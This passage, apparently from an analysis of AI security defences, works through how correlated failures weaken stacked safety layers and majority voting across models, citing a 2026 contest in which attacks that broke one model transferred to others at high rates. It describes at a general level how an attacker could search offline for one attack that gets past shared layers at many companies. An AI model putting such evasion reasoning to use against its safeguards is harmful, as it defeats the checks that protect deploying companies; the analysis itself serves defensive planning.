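*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent and 5.5% if the correlation between them is 0.5. In the correlated case, the second layer still helps, but much less than testing it alone would suggest. If every company buys the same two layers, though, an attacker can search offline for an attack that gets past both and use it against all of them.

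Differences between companies' models limit how many companies one attack can reach, but they don't protect a company whose model is vulnerable. Companies can also combine several models internally. Suppose there are ten models, and each company picks three at random and acts on their majority vote. An attack that breaks three of the ten will beat the vote at 18% of companies, compared with 30% if each company had used one model. If it breaks five, both figures are 50%. If it breaks eight, the vote fails at 93% of companies, and a single model would be safer, failing at 80%.

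Voting therefore helps only against attacks that work on fewer than half of the available models. In the 2026 contest, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A company facing such attacks could pay to run three models and be no safer than with one.
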